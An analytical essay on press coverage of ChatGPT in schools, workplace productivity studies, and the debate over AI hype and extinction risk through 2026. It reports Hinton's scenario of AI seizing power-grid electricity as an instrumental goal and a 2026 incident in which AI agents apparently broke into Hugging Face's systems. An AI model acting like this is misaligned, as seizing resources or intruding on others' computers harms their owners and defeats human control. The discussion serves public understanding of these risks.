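Schools reacted to ChatGPT much faster than art studios had to DALL-E. Los Angeles Unified, the second-largest school district in the US, blocked OpenAI's website within days. By January, districts in New York, Virginia and elsewhere had followed, as had Queensland and New South Wales in Australia. Jenna Lyle, a spokeswoman for New York City's education department, told The Washington Post that the tool "does not build critical-thinking and problem-solving skills".

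In April 2023, Heaven argued in *ChatGPT is going to change education, not destroy it* that calls to ban ChatGPT had been "a dumb reaction to some very smart software". He found the initial panic understandable, since ChatGPT could write a passable essay on almost anything and teachers could hardly tell it from a student's work. But he thought bans were futile because the software was here to stay, and possibly counterproductive because students would need to know how to use it.

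His best example came from Emily Donahoe, a writing tutor at the University of Mississippi. She used to ask students to write an argument and then graded the text. Now she had them:

1. generate an argument with ChatGPT;
2. annotate it, judging how well it would work for a specific audience;
3. hand in a rewrite that acted on their own criticism.

The assignment moves the student's effort from writing a first draft to judging one. Donahoe found that it helped some students get past the fear of a blank page, which was not what she was trying to teach anyway. A student can also ask ChatGPT for the annotations and the rewrite, a weakness Heaven did not raise.

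David Smith, a professor of bioscience education at Sheffield Hallam University, planned to grade the prompts students gave chatbots along with their essays, or even instead of the essays. During the pandemic he had concluded that searching Google well was a skill worth teaching, and he thought the same of using chatbots. Smith also wanted to teach students to understand the answers they got. A good prompt shows that a student knows what to ask, but it is weaker evidence that the student understood the answer.

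Others suggested using chatbots as debating opponents, as tutors that adapt to each pupil, or as a source of flawed essays for students to correct. Helen Crompton of Old Dominion University said that if ChatGPT made an assignment easy to cheat on, teachers should throw out the assignment. Richard Culatta, who ran a nonprofit that promotes technology in teaching, said school assessments had been "in zombie mode for a long time".

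Heaven's choice of sources favoured his conclusion. The bans he criticised were in school districts, but the four educators he interviewed besides Culatta all worked at universities. Crompton had previously taught in schools for 16 years. School teachers with a set curriculum and five classes a day often can't redesign an assignment over a weekend, as university teachers can. The other people Heaven quoted included an OpenAI spokesperson and the chief executive of Quizlet, which had just built ChatGPT into its study app. He took Lyle's defence of the New York ban from a newspaper, and he quoted no students.

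Heaven conceded that many teachers were too overworked, under-resourced and tied to performance targets to take advantage of chatbots. He also acknowledged that cheating had become easier than ever and that none of the educators he spoke to had a fix. Donahoe told him that when an assignment's goal is to summarise information, ChatGPT's work would be "virtually indistinguishable from an A answer". She said that some students struggled to move beyond its output, and that her experiment might turn out not to have worked at all.

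Heaven mentioned the overworked teachers early on but left cheating and Donahoe's doubts until near the end of a long article. At least one reader took away mainly the optimism. Jonathan Gold, who worked at a school in Rhode Island, recommended the article to fellow educators in *Open not Sacrificing* as "a welcome rejoinder" to alarmist coverage (Gold, 2023), so enthusiasm for Heaven's view extended beyond universities.

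### What the Walton survey measured

For wider evidence, Heaven cited a survey commissioned by the Walton Family Foundation. According to the foundation's *ChatGPT Used by Teachers More Than Students* (2023), pollsters questioned 1,002 American school teachers and 1,000 students aged 12 to 17 online in the first week of February 2023. Just over half of the teachers had used ChatGPT. Heaven reported that only a third of the students had, and that 88% of the teachers and 79% of the students who had used it called its effect positive.

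Those two percentages cover only people who had tried ChatGPT. Satisfied users made up about 45% of all teachers surveyed and 26% of all students. In July, Prothero (2023), in *More Teachers Are Embracing ChatGPT. Students?*, reported from a second survey that 54% of teachers and 35% of students saw a positive effect. If the July figures refer to all respondents, as they seem to, the comparable February figure for students is 26%, not 79%. Approval would then have risen in both groups, mainly because more people had tried ChatGPT.

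Opinions gathered two months after a product's release are good evidence of who is trying it and whether they like it. They can't show whether students learn more, because a student who finishes homework faster may sincerely call that a positive effect. Answers also depend on how the question is worded. The Walton Family Foundation's *The Value of AI in Today's Classrooms* (2024) reported that more than 80% of teachers surveyed that May said AI had had a positive impact on education, yet Education Week (2024) reported that teachers' favourable feelings had fallen by 11 percentage points in a year.

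Heaven left out the February survey's figure on cheating. The foundation wrote that "only" 15% of students admitted using ChatGPT without permission. But if a third of students had used it, nearly half of those users had done so without permission. Not all of that was cheating, and some students who cheated probably didn't admit it. Still, the figure fits poorly with Smith's remark to Heaven that the whole affair was "a storm in a teacup".

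### Rotman on the economy

In *ChatGPT is about to revolutionize the economy*, published in MIT Technology Review in March 2023, David Rotman asked who would benefit if chatbots made office workers faster. He began by noting that productivity, the value workers produce per hour, had grown slowly in the US and most other rich countries since about 2005, and that wages had stagnated for many people. Most of the growth came from a few sectors and cities.

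Rotman thought generative AI might help, and pointed to a new experiment by two MIT doctoral students. In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang (2023) gave 444 professionals two short writing tasks typical of their jobs, such as a press release or a delicate email. Between the tasks, a random half of them signed up for ChatGPT and learned to use it. The ChatGPT group took an average of 17 minutes on the second task, against 27 for the others. Experienced people from the same occupations graded the texts without knowing which group had written them, and gave the ChatGPT group's work 4.5 out of 7, against 3.8 for the others' work.

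People who had done badly on the first task gained the most. The correlation between a person's grades on the two tasks was 0.49 without ChatGPT and 0.25 with it, so about half of the initial inequality disappeared. This was the hopeful result for Rotman's argument because it suggested that the technology could help less skilled workers.

But in the same experiment, 68% of the participants with access to ChatGPT said they had submitted its first output without editing it. Their texts did not get higher grades than ChatGPT's raw output, even when the researchers paid extra for top marks. Weaker writers had caught up largely because ChatGPT was doing the writing. An employer could see that as a reason to train its weaker writers or to employ fewer writers.

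According to faun.dev's summary of *ChatGPT is about to revolutionize the economy*, Rotman argued that the outcome depended on whether companies built AI to extend what less skilled workers can do or pursued human-like abilities that replace people, push down wages and worsen inequality. Noy and Zhang's experiment supports his claim that both outcomes were possible, but it can't show which is more likely, because the tasks lasted less than half an hour and the researchers didn't measure wages or employment.

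The economist Paul Krugman argued that large economic effects would take longer than many people expected, because electrification and computers had taken decades to have much effect (Fortune, 2023). Rotman and Krugman could both be right, since Rotman was writing mainly about the direction of change and Krugman about its speed.

*ChatGPT and the Labor Market* (Huseynov, 2023) used Rotman's article in an experiment with 716 American students. They estimated their chances of earning more than the median graduate's starting salary, read either an optimistic or a pessimistic passage adapted from the article, and then estimated again. Estimates fell by about 10% on average after the pessimistic passage and about 4% after the optimistic one, though neither passage changed the salary students expected. Every student read about AI, so the smaller drop may come from asking the same question twice.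 The difference between the two drops is firmer evidence that the tone of such coverage affects readers.

### What students have learned since

Heaven predicted that chatbots were in classrooms to stay, and so far he has been right. Slashdot's *AI Boosted Homework Scores, Then Exam Scores Dropped* (2026) quotes The Economist's report that 80% of undergraduates in rich countries used AI in their studies, and 94% in Britain in more recent polls. Earlier educational software often helped only the students who used it as intended, about 5% of them. In *The 50 Percent Problem*, Benjamin Riley (2026), a critic of AI in schools, observed that students worldwide have taken up generative AI of their own accord, which he noted is unusual.

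A study in China suggests that students who use AI may learn less. Three economists at Stockholm University and the University of Hong Kong followed 26,811 secondary school students in one county from September 2022 to June 2025, as AI use rose from almost none to 80%. The Chinese technology outlet GeekPark describes the study in *越会用AI的人，学习能力退化得越快* (2026). Students who used AI got homework marks 18% higher and spent 45 minutes on an assignment instead of 64, but they scored 20% lower than non-users in monthly exams without AI. The researchers suggested that AI gives students a deceptive sense of fluency, according to Zhang (2026) in *Using AI could reduce exam scores by a fifth*.

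The exam gap is 1.4 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average AI user would rank below about nine in ten non-users. That seems too large for homework help alone to explain. The researchers did not assign AI to students at random, and students who were already falling behind may have been quicker to adopt it. The homework result is more convincing. Students with better homework used to do better on exams, but among AI users, those with the best homework did worst. In this county, the old assignments stopped measuring learning, as Crompton and Culatta had predicted.

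Randomised experiments avoid the bias that arises when students choose whether to use AI, and their results vary with the kind of help the AI gives. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) summarises two. In the first, Bastani and colleagues gave some high-school students a largely unrestricted chatbot for mathematics practice and others a tutor that followed teachers' guidance. Both groups did better while practising. On a later exam without help, students who had used the unrestricted chatbot did worse than students who had not been given AI. The tutor largely avoided this harm but did not produce a clear gain. In the second, university physics students learned more from a carefully designed AI tutor than in active-learning classes, at least on immediate tests.

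Later trials have also been mixed. Google and the teaching platform Eedi tested an AI tutor on 165 British pupils in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025). Pupils with the AI tutor solved 66.2% of new problems on the next topic, compared with 60.7% for pupils with human tutors only. But human experts checked every message before the pupil saw it, so the trial is weak evidence about a chatbot on its own. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes one trial in which students with AI did no better on an unaided exam and attempted fewer practice questions, and another in which a ChatGPT group scored 0.4 standard deviations higher on an orthopaedics exam. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (November 2026) added a much broader positive result, again for AI that teachers had designed.

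Whether an AI tutor helps students learn may depend on its design. In a trial with students learning mathematical proof, described in *Generative AI alone may not be enough* (2025), an AI tutor raised homework scores but had no significant overall effect on exam scores. Students who often used its chatbot tended to do worse on the exam, though they may have turned to it because they were struggling. A separate feature, which reviewed proofs after students had written them themselves, improved exam results, particularly for students with little confidence.

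Donahoe's assignment reverses that order by having the chatbot write first and the student criticise the result. The closest large-scale evidence is from the OECD's international tests of 760,000 students. *What AI is doing to how children learn* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that scores were lower where AI wrote the essay, unless lessons had taught students to check its work. That supports Donahoe's approach, although schools that teach checking may be better in other ways. *Students are using AI in school and test scores are down* (Hong, 2026) reports that, in the same OECD data, near-daily users did worse, while students who used AI once or twice a week performed much like non-users.

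The teachers in Heaven's article were right that a well-designed assignment can make AI useful, but the article gave too little weight to what students do without one. The Chinese students mostly used general chatbots such as Doubao and DeepSeek, which will just give the answer. Riley (2026), in *The Penalty Students Pay for Using AI*, argues that teenagers are willingly automating their thinking and that adults seem unwilling to stop them. Lyle's objection that ChatGPT does not build problem-solving skills has held up better than Heaven's word "dumb", even though blocking the site on school networks could never have kept students from using it at home. Smith's forecast of a "storm in a teacup" was wrong. Culatta also predicted that within five years it would feel strange to read material written for somebody else, and that forecast remains open until 2028.

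Cheating is harder to count. A student who says they use AI may mean that it explained a theorem or that it wrote the essay, and some teachers allow both. The Chinese homework marks are better evidence than students' own admissions, because they show a good mark no longer guarantees that the student can do the work.

### Work and art since

Noy and Zhang's main finding held up in peer review. The version published in Science reported a 40% saving in time and an 18% gain in quality, according to MIT News. Rotman's forecast that language models would change office work looks sound, but it is too early to say whether the gains will spread. To find out, researchers would need years of data on wages and hiring, and a way to separate the effect of AI from other influences. Even a fall in employment among writers would not settle the question if the same tools let other people earn more.

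Trillo's free weekends depend on the same unsettled question. Part of the harm Rutkowski feared had already happened when he described it, since strangers' pictures were appearing under his name. How much income artists have lost to such imitations is much less certain, and counting the prompts that contain an artist's name doesn't measure it. Many people who typed "Greg Rutkowski" would never have hired him, and a studio could stop hiring illustrators without using any artist's name in its prompts.

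## Hype, present harms and extinction risk

Hype means claims about a technology that go beyond the evidence. MIT Technology Review's writers first saw it in AI companies' promises. From the spring of 2023, they also saw it in warnings about existential risk, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a comparable, irreversible catastrophe. The Algorithm ran regular commentary on both.

### The Algorithm in 2023

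Heikkilä wrote the newsletter in the first person, with jokes and frank opinions. In *Four trends that changed AI in 2023*, the edition of 18 December, she described search chatbots' mistakes as embarrassing "and, let's be honest, hilarious". The main essay came first, then "Deeper Learning", a summary of one longer story, and "Bits and Bytes", a handful of short news items.

Her four trends were that generative AI had left the laboratory with no clear direction, that researchers had learned a lot about language models but still understood very little, that "AI doomerism" had gone mainstream, and that governments had begun to regulate AI. Most of her complaints were about companies. She had devoted a February edition to OpenAI's attempts to make ChatGPT safer, and by December she thought many such attempts across the industry were only quick fixes, such as banning the word "placenta" from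 image generator prompts to prevent gore. She placed her hopes in lawmakers, researchers and artists, and welcomed the European Union's AI Act and Nightshade, a tool that lets artists corrupt the training data of image generators.

Her scepticism sometimes went too far. She wrote that no AI application had become "an overnight success", a few lines after mentioning ChatGPT's "runaway success". She probably meant the products that followed ChatGPT, and she had a point about AI search.

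A June edition had dealt with the sudden attention to extinction risk. Its opening, which the technology site OODA Loop reproduced, described how public discussion had moved in six months from chatbots that write funny sea shanties to AI systems that could end humanity, and included the question "Who else is feeling whiplash?" The edition then quoted Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, who compared the warnings to ghost stories. It added that she "sums it up nicely". The newsletter distrusted both the sales talk and the predictions of doom, and on extinction it sided with the sceptics.

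The December edition carried the line "Sponsored by Infosys Cobalt" above Heikkilä's name. It also carried an advertisement for a cloud computing report produced in partnership with Infosys Cobalt. Infosys is an Indian technology company that sells cloud and AI services to businesses, so it benefits when they adopt AI. The magazine's general promise of coverage free of any influence should apply to sponsors as well as to MIT. In this edition, the magazine labelled the sponsorship clearly but did not explain what the sponsor had paid for or whether it saw the text in advance. Nothing in Heikkilä's essay reads like a favour to Infosys, and she told readers that the value of generative AI was still unproven. One edition is not enough to rule out subtler effects, such as a sponsored newsletter avoiding certain subjects.

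### Hinton's reasons for alarm

Geoffrey Hinton was harder to dismiss as a storyteller because he had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for his work on neural networks. Heaven interviewed him for *Geoffrey Hinton tells us why he's now scared of the tech he helped build* (May 2023), four days before the announcement that he was quitting Google.

Hinton had long assumed that artificial networks were poor imitations of brains, but now he thought they might be better at learning. He told Heaven that a human brain has about 100 trillion connections and a large language model has a trillion at most, yet GPT-4 knew hundreds of times more than any one person. He also pointed out that people have to explain what they learn to one another, while identical networks can share it by copying the strengths of their connections. Thousands of copies can therefore each learn something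 different and pass it on to all the others.

The comparison of connections shows that a network can store facts compactly. It doesn't show that the network learns efficiently from each fact, because GPT-4 got its wide knowledge from far more text than anybody could read in a lifetime. Hinton replied that a trained model can pick up a new task from a few examples, as a person can. The point about copying doesn't depend on this dispute, because it follows from how the networks work.

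To explain why a better learner would be dangerous, Hinton argued that a machine able to choose its own intermediate goals will tend to choose ones that help with almost any goal, such as getting more energy. His example was robots rerouting the power grid to give themselves more electricity. Such robots could be dangerous without hating people or wanting to rule them, if they had a goal, the ability to plan and no effective restraint. Hinton could not yet show that any existing system had all three.

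AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* has since cited the interview to make the opposite case, that those who speak loudest about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry. Hinton did help build the technology, but when he gave the interview he was about to leave the company that employed him to do so.

### "The biggest meme in AI"

At the end of May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, published a 22-word statement. The signatories declared that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They included Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with him, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis.

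In *How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI*, Heaven asked the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, about the wording. Hendrycks said that "existential risk" would have worked like a Rorschach test, with everybody seeing something different. The organisers chose "risk of extinction" to make clear that they did not mean damage to the economy, even though many of them worried about other risks too. This made the subject precise, but the statement contains no probability, date or mechanism, so somebody who put the chance of extinction at 1% could sign it beside somebody who put it at 50%.

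Whittaker told Heaven that there was no more evidence for such risks "now than there was in 1950". She called the belief closer to religious fervour than to science, and thought that talking with chatbots had made it seem plausible, because people imagine that a machine that can imitate human conversation can do much else. Jenna Burrell, research director at Data & Society, which studies the social effects of technology, objected that talk of extinction skims over present harms and "suggests that we haven't seen real or serious harm yet".

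François Chollet, an AI researcher at Google, said the leading companies needed the public to believe that human-level AI was coming and that they were the ones building it. Burrell suspected that the threat of real regulation had prompted some of the warnings, since a company can agree to worry about a future superintelligence without changing what it sells today.

Heaven also set out the argument for the risk, as Low (2023), in *The Reason Extinction Risk Has Become AI's Biggest Meme*, reproduced it. Karina Vold, a philosopher at the University of Toronto who signed the statement, had given it three premises in a 2017 paper:

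1. People might build a machine more intelligent than any other intelligence.
2. They might be unable to control it.
3. It might do things they do not want.

Heaven concluded that people could therefore build a machine that does unwanted things, "up to and including wiping us out", and be unable to stop it. As he worded it, the conclusion doesn't quite follow, because three things can each be possible without being possible together, just as a coin can land heads or tails but not both. The argument works only if all three premises are true of the same machine. There is no obvious reason why they couldn't be, but people dispute how likely that is. The combined probability is one in eight if each premise has an even chance of being true, given the ones before it, and one in a thousand if each has a one-in-ten chance.

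Vold conceded that nobody can check such estimates against experience, because the event has never happened. Heaven used this to explain why the scenarios sound like science fiction. But the lack of experience is an equally good reason to doubt anyone who is confident that the event won't happen.

### Why people believe in a risk, and whether it is real

Heaven's article is mostly about why the old idea of extinction risk from AI had suddenly spread, which is a fair subject for a reporter. His sources had good explanations: ChatGPT's fame, the unnerving new experience of conversing with it, commercial interest, and the appeal of a good story. But these explanations don't establish whether the risk is real, since people can believe something true for bad reasons.

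Explanations based on self-interest also fit only some of the signatories. Altman and Hassabis ran companies that might gain from seeming to build something powerful, but Hinton had left Google and Vold worked at a university. Self-interest could influence the other side as well. Yann LeCun, who called the fears "preposterously ridiculous", was chief scientist at Meta, and Aidan Gomez, who called them "an absurd use of our time", ran the AI company Cohere. Altman's job is no more a reason to reject his view than their jobs are to reject theirs.

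Whittaker's objection addresses whether the risk is real, and it is right about direct evidence: no AI had escaped human control and threatened humanity. But evidence can also bear on each premise separately. GPT-4 was better evidence than anything available in 1950 that machines might one day outdo people at intellectual work, though it was much weaker evidence about whether people would lose control of them. Andrew Ng, who cofounded Google's AI lab, had compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars in 2015. He now gave Heaven a more careful answer than Whittaker's, saying that he was keeping an open mind because AI was progressing so quickly, but still struggled to see how it could cause extinction.

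Heikkilä's December edition shows how easily a writer can slide from asking whether a claim is true to asking who holds it and why. She introduced existential risk as a hypothesis that people will one day build AI far smarter than themselves, with grave consequences. In the next sentence she called it "an ideology championed by many in Silicon Valley".

The magazine's worry about present harms doesn't depend on whether extinction is possible. Heaven argued that budgets and attention are limited, so lawmakers who focus on hypothetical catastrophes may neglect discriminatory hiring software or misinformation. *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* (Bender, 2023) made the same case in Scientific American. Heikkilä's December edition contains evidence against this claim about politics. She wrote that attention to extreme harm had "animated lawmakers all over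 the world", and the AI Act she welcomed included bans on particular uses of AI, such as facial recognition by police in public places. The fear of extinction may have helped to pass rules about present harms. It may also have kept lawmakers from writing other rules, but that is much harder to detect.

### Too dismissive, or too generous?

Readers who took the risk seriously had grounds to complain that Heaven treated an argument as a fashion. He called it a meme and headed one part of the article "The doom contagion". All three of the organisations he mentioned have agendas, but he called only the Center for AI Safety "agenda-pushing". He described Data & Society and the AI Now Institute, which Whittaker had cofounded, as organisations that study the effects of technology. But he did set out Vold's premises and report that some researchers feared carelessly used "dumb machines" as well as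 superintelligent ones, which is more than many sceptical articles did. A reader commenting on a Techdirt post that mocked the "doomers" complained that the technology site had never replied to their arguments step by step.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, the communication researcher who wrote that post, made the opposite complaint about the press in general. In Techdirt's *2023: The Year Of AI Panic*, she argued that reporters first wrote about copyright and cheating, then began competing for the most frightening headline after Roose's conversation with Bing. She also wrote that Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker in the effective altruism movement, supplied over 90% of the Center for AI Safety's funds. Effective altruists try to find where donations do the most good, and many prioritise existential risk. According to Weiss-Blatt, Elon Musk supplied nearly 90% of the funds of the Future of Life Institute,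 which had organised an open letter in March calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

Her figure of nearly 90% for Musk's share of the institute's funding presumably leaves out a cryptocurrency donation made in 2021. In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, she wrote that this donation was worth more than half a billion dollars. Musk would have had to give billions to supply nearly 90% of a total that included it.

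Weiss-Blatt wanted reporters to ask who is warning, what ideas shaped the warning and who pays for the work. Heaven handled the first question well. But where he introduced the center as agenda-pushing, he did not say what the agenda was or who paid for it, which would have been more useful to readers than the adjective. Still, funding is evidence about motive, not about whether the risk is real, because a donor who believes in a danger will pay for research on it either way.

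Weiss-Blatt's charge that the press gave too much space to doom fits other outlets better than this magazine. TIME put "The End of Humanity" on its cover in June 2023, the same month Heaven asked why so many people believed in it. Weiss-Blatt cited a Columbia University study which found that early coverage of ChatGPT swung between utopia and dystopia, and a British analysis in which only 13% of headlines concerned helpful or positive uses. As she reported them, neither result is specific to MIT Technology Review. The other 87% of headlines in the British analysis were not necessarily about doom, since they would include any about cheating and neutral ones about product launches.

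Scholars have credited the magazine with deflating hype. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024), a paper on hype among researchers, cites Heaven's 2022 reporting in a passage on inflated claims, including those for Galactica, that gained little support or that critics quickly debunked. The citation reflects well on Heaven but does not establish the quality of the magazine's coverage as a whole.

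### Hype Correction

In December 2025, the magazine returned to the subject with a series called Hype Correction, which was a finalist for the Online Journalism Awards. In its description of the series on the awards' *Hype Correction* page, the magazine promised to avoid both "scaremongering and boosterism". The series included a profile of Altman through his own words, an explanation of what an AI bubble might look like, a long report on whether coding tools make programmers more productive, and an article on why AI had not replaced lawyers.

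Heaven's opening essay, MIT Technology Review's *The great AI hype correction of 2025* (2025), declared a "year of reckoning". He wrote that the heads of AI companies had made promises they couldn't keep, such as that AI would replace office workers and make scientific discoveries, and that surveys showed business use of AI stalling. Slow adoption is good evidence against a promise of quick profits, but weak evidence about what the models can do, because companies adopt even useful tools slowly. His inclusion of scientific discovery was already questionable, because two years earlier "Bits and Bytes" had linked to the magazine's own report that Google DeepMind had used a language model to solve a long-standing mathematical puzzle.

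The series gave people who feared AI more room to speak for themselves than Heaven's 2023 article had, which mostly quoted people explaining the fear or rejecting it. Garrison Lovely, who was writing a book on the subject, contributed interviews with Hinton, Bengio and others about why they were still worried, as he announced in Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*.

### September 2026

Alarm soon grew inside the companies. *The AI Tipping Point*, a TIME cover story (Perrigo, 2026), described the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had warned about where the technology was heading. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay of nearly 4,000 words. His central demand, quoted in *Is there any truth to the AI doom talk?* (Hardy, 2026), was that "we must slow the pace" at which companies improve their models. Altman, Hassabis and Musk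 agreed with him.

Heaven responded two days later with *The AI industry has taken a doomer turn. What now?* He found the agreement remarkable because Musk and Altman had been attacking each other in court months before. OpenAI's AI agents had recently hacked Hugging Face, which helped cause the alarm. The magazine's Japanese edition introduced his article with the finding that the models involved were defective because their training had gone wrong, rather than too clever. It asked whether the companies wanted to limit the risk or deal with their own crises.

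That diagnosis is still cause for concern. In Heaven's June 2023 article, Hendrycks had said that an AI system could be disastrous because it was broken, not because it was all-powerful. A badly trained agent that breaks into another company's computers is a small example of what he meant. It is evidence for Vold's third premise, that machines might do things people do not want, but it doesn't show that extinction is likely.

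Other writers were divided much as they had been in 2023. In *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, Bode (2026) argued that the press's obsession with doomsday hid the failure of American regulators. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, Futrelle (2026) wanted readers to be afraid and governments to regulate aggressively. Both wanted working regulators, though they disagreed about the danger. In *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, Karpf (2026) accepted that the insiders sincerely believed their warnings, but said this was no reason for anyone else to believe them.

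The magazine's reporters no longer agreed with each other. In *Could AI really kill us all? Your questions, answered*, Grace Huckins, an AI reporter, thought it unlikely that AI would kill everyone. But she wrote that the doomers' predictions about what AI could do, and how hard it would be to make it behave, had been uncomfortably accurate in recent years, which was reason enough to take them seriously. Heaven could imagine people dying in an attack by AI agents on vital infrastructure, or from a pathogen designed with AI, but he answered no to the question of whether AI would kill all of humanity. Huckins's answer is easier to defend because, unlike a flat no, it allows for the doomers' record. Accurate smaller predictions don't prove the largest one, but they should somewhat raise a reader's estimate of its likelihood.

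Four days later the magazine published a much more sceptical opinion piece, *Don't be fooled by this summer of AI hype*, in which Gebru and Bender (2026) argued that the companies had exaggerated their models' skill at hacking and mathematics. Timnit Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Emily Bender directs a computational linguistics laboratory at the University of Washington (bianet's Turkish translation, *Bu yazın yapay zekâ abartısına aldanmayın*, 2026). They blamed the Hugging Face incident on poor security and objected that the phrase "rogue model" shifts responsibility from a company to its product. This objection holds however capable the models are, because a company is responsible if its software breaks into someone else's computers.

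They also doubted Anthropic's claim, made at the end of April, that its Claude Mythos model was better than most security experts at finding software flaws. Weak defences make an attack easier, but the agents still had to get in, so blaming a break-in on poor security doesn't show that the models involved lacked skill.

Gebru and Bender argued that the summer's mathematical results were less novel than the companies implied. Novelty is fair to question, but a result can be correct without being novel. Mathematicians normally build on earlier work, and a proof that recombines known ideas still proves its theorem. Other mathematicians can check it line by line, whatever the company that announced it stands to gain. Real skill at mathematics would make Vold's first premise, that machines might surpass human intelligence, easier to believe than it was in 2023, but it would not settle whether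 people could control such a machine.
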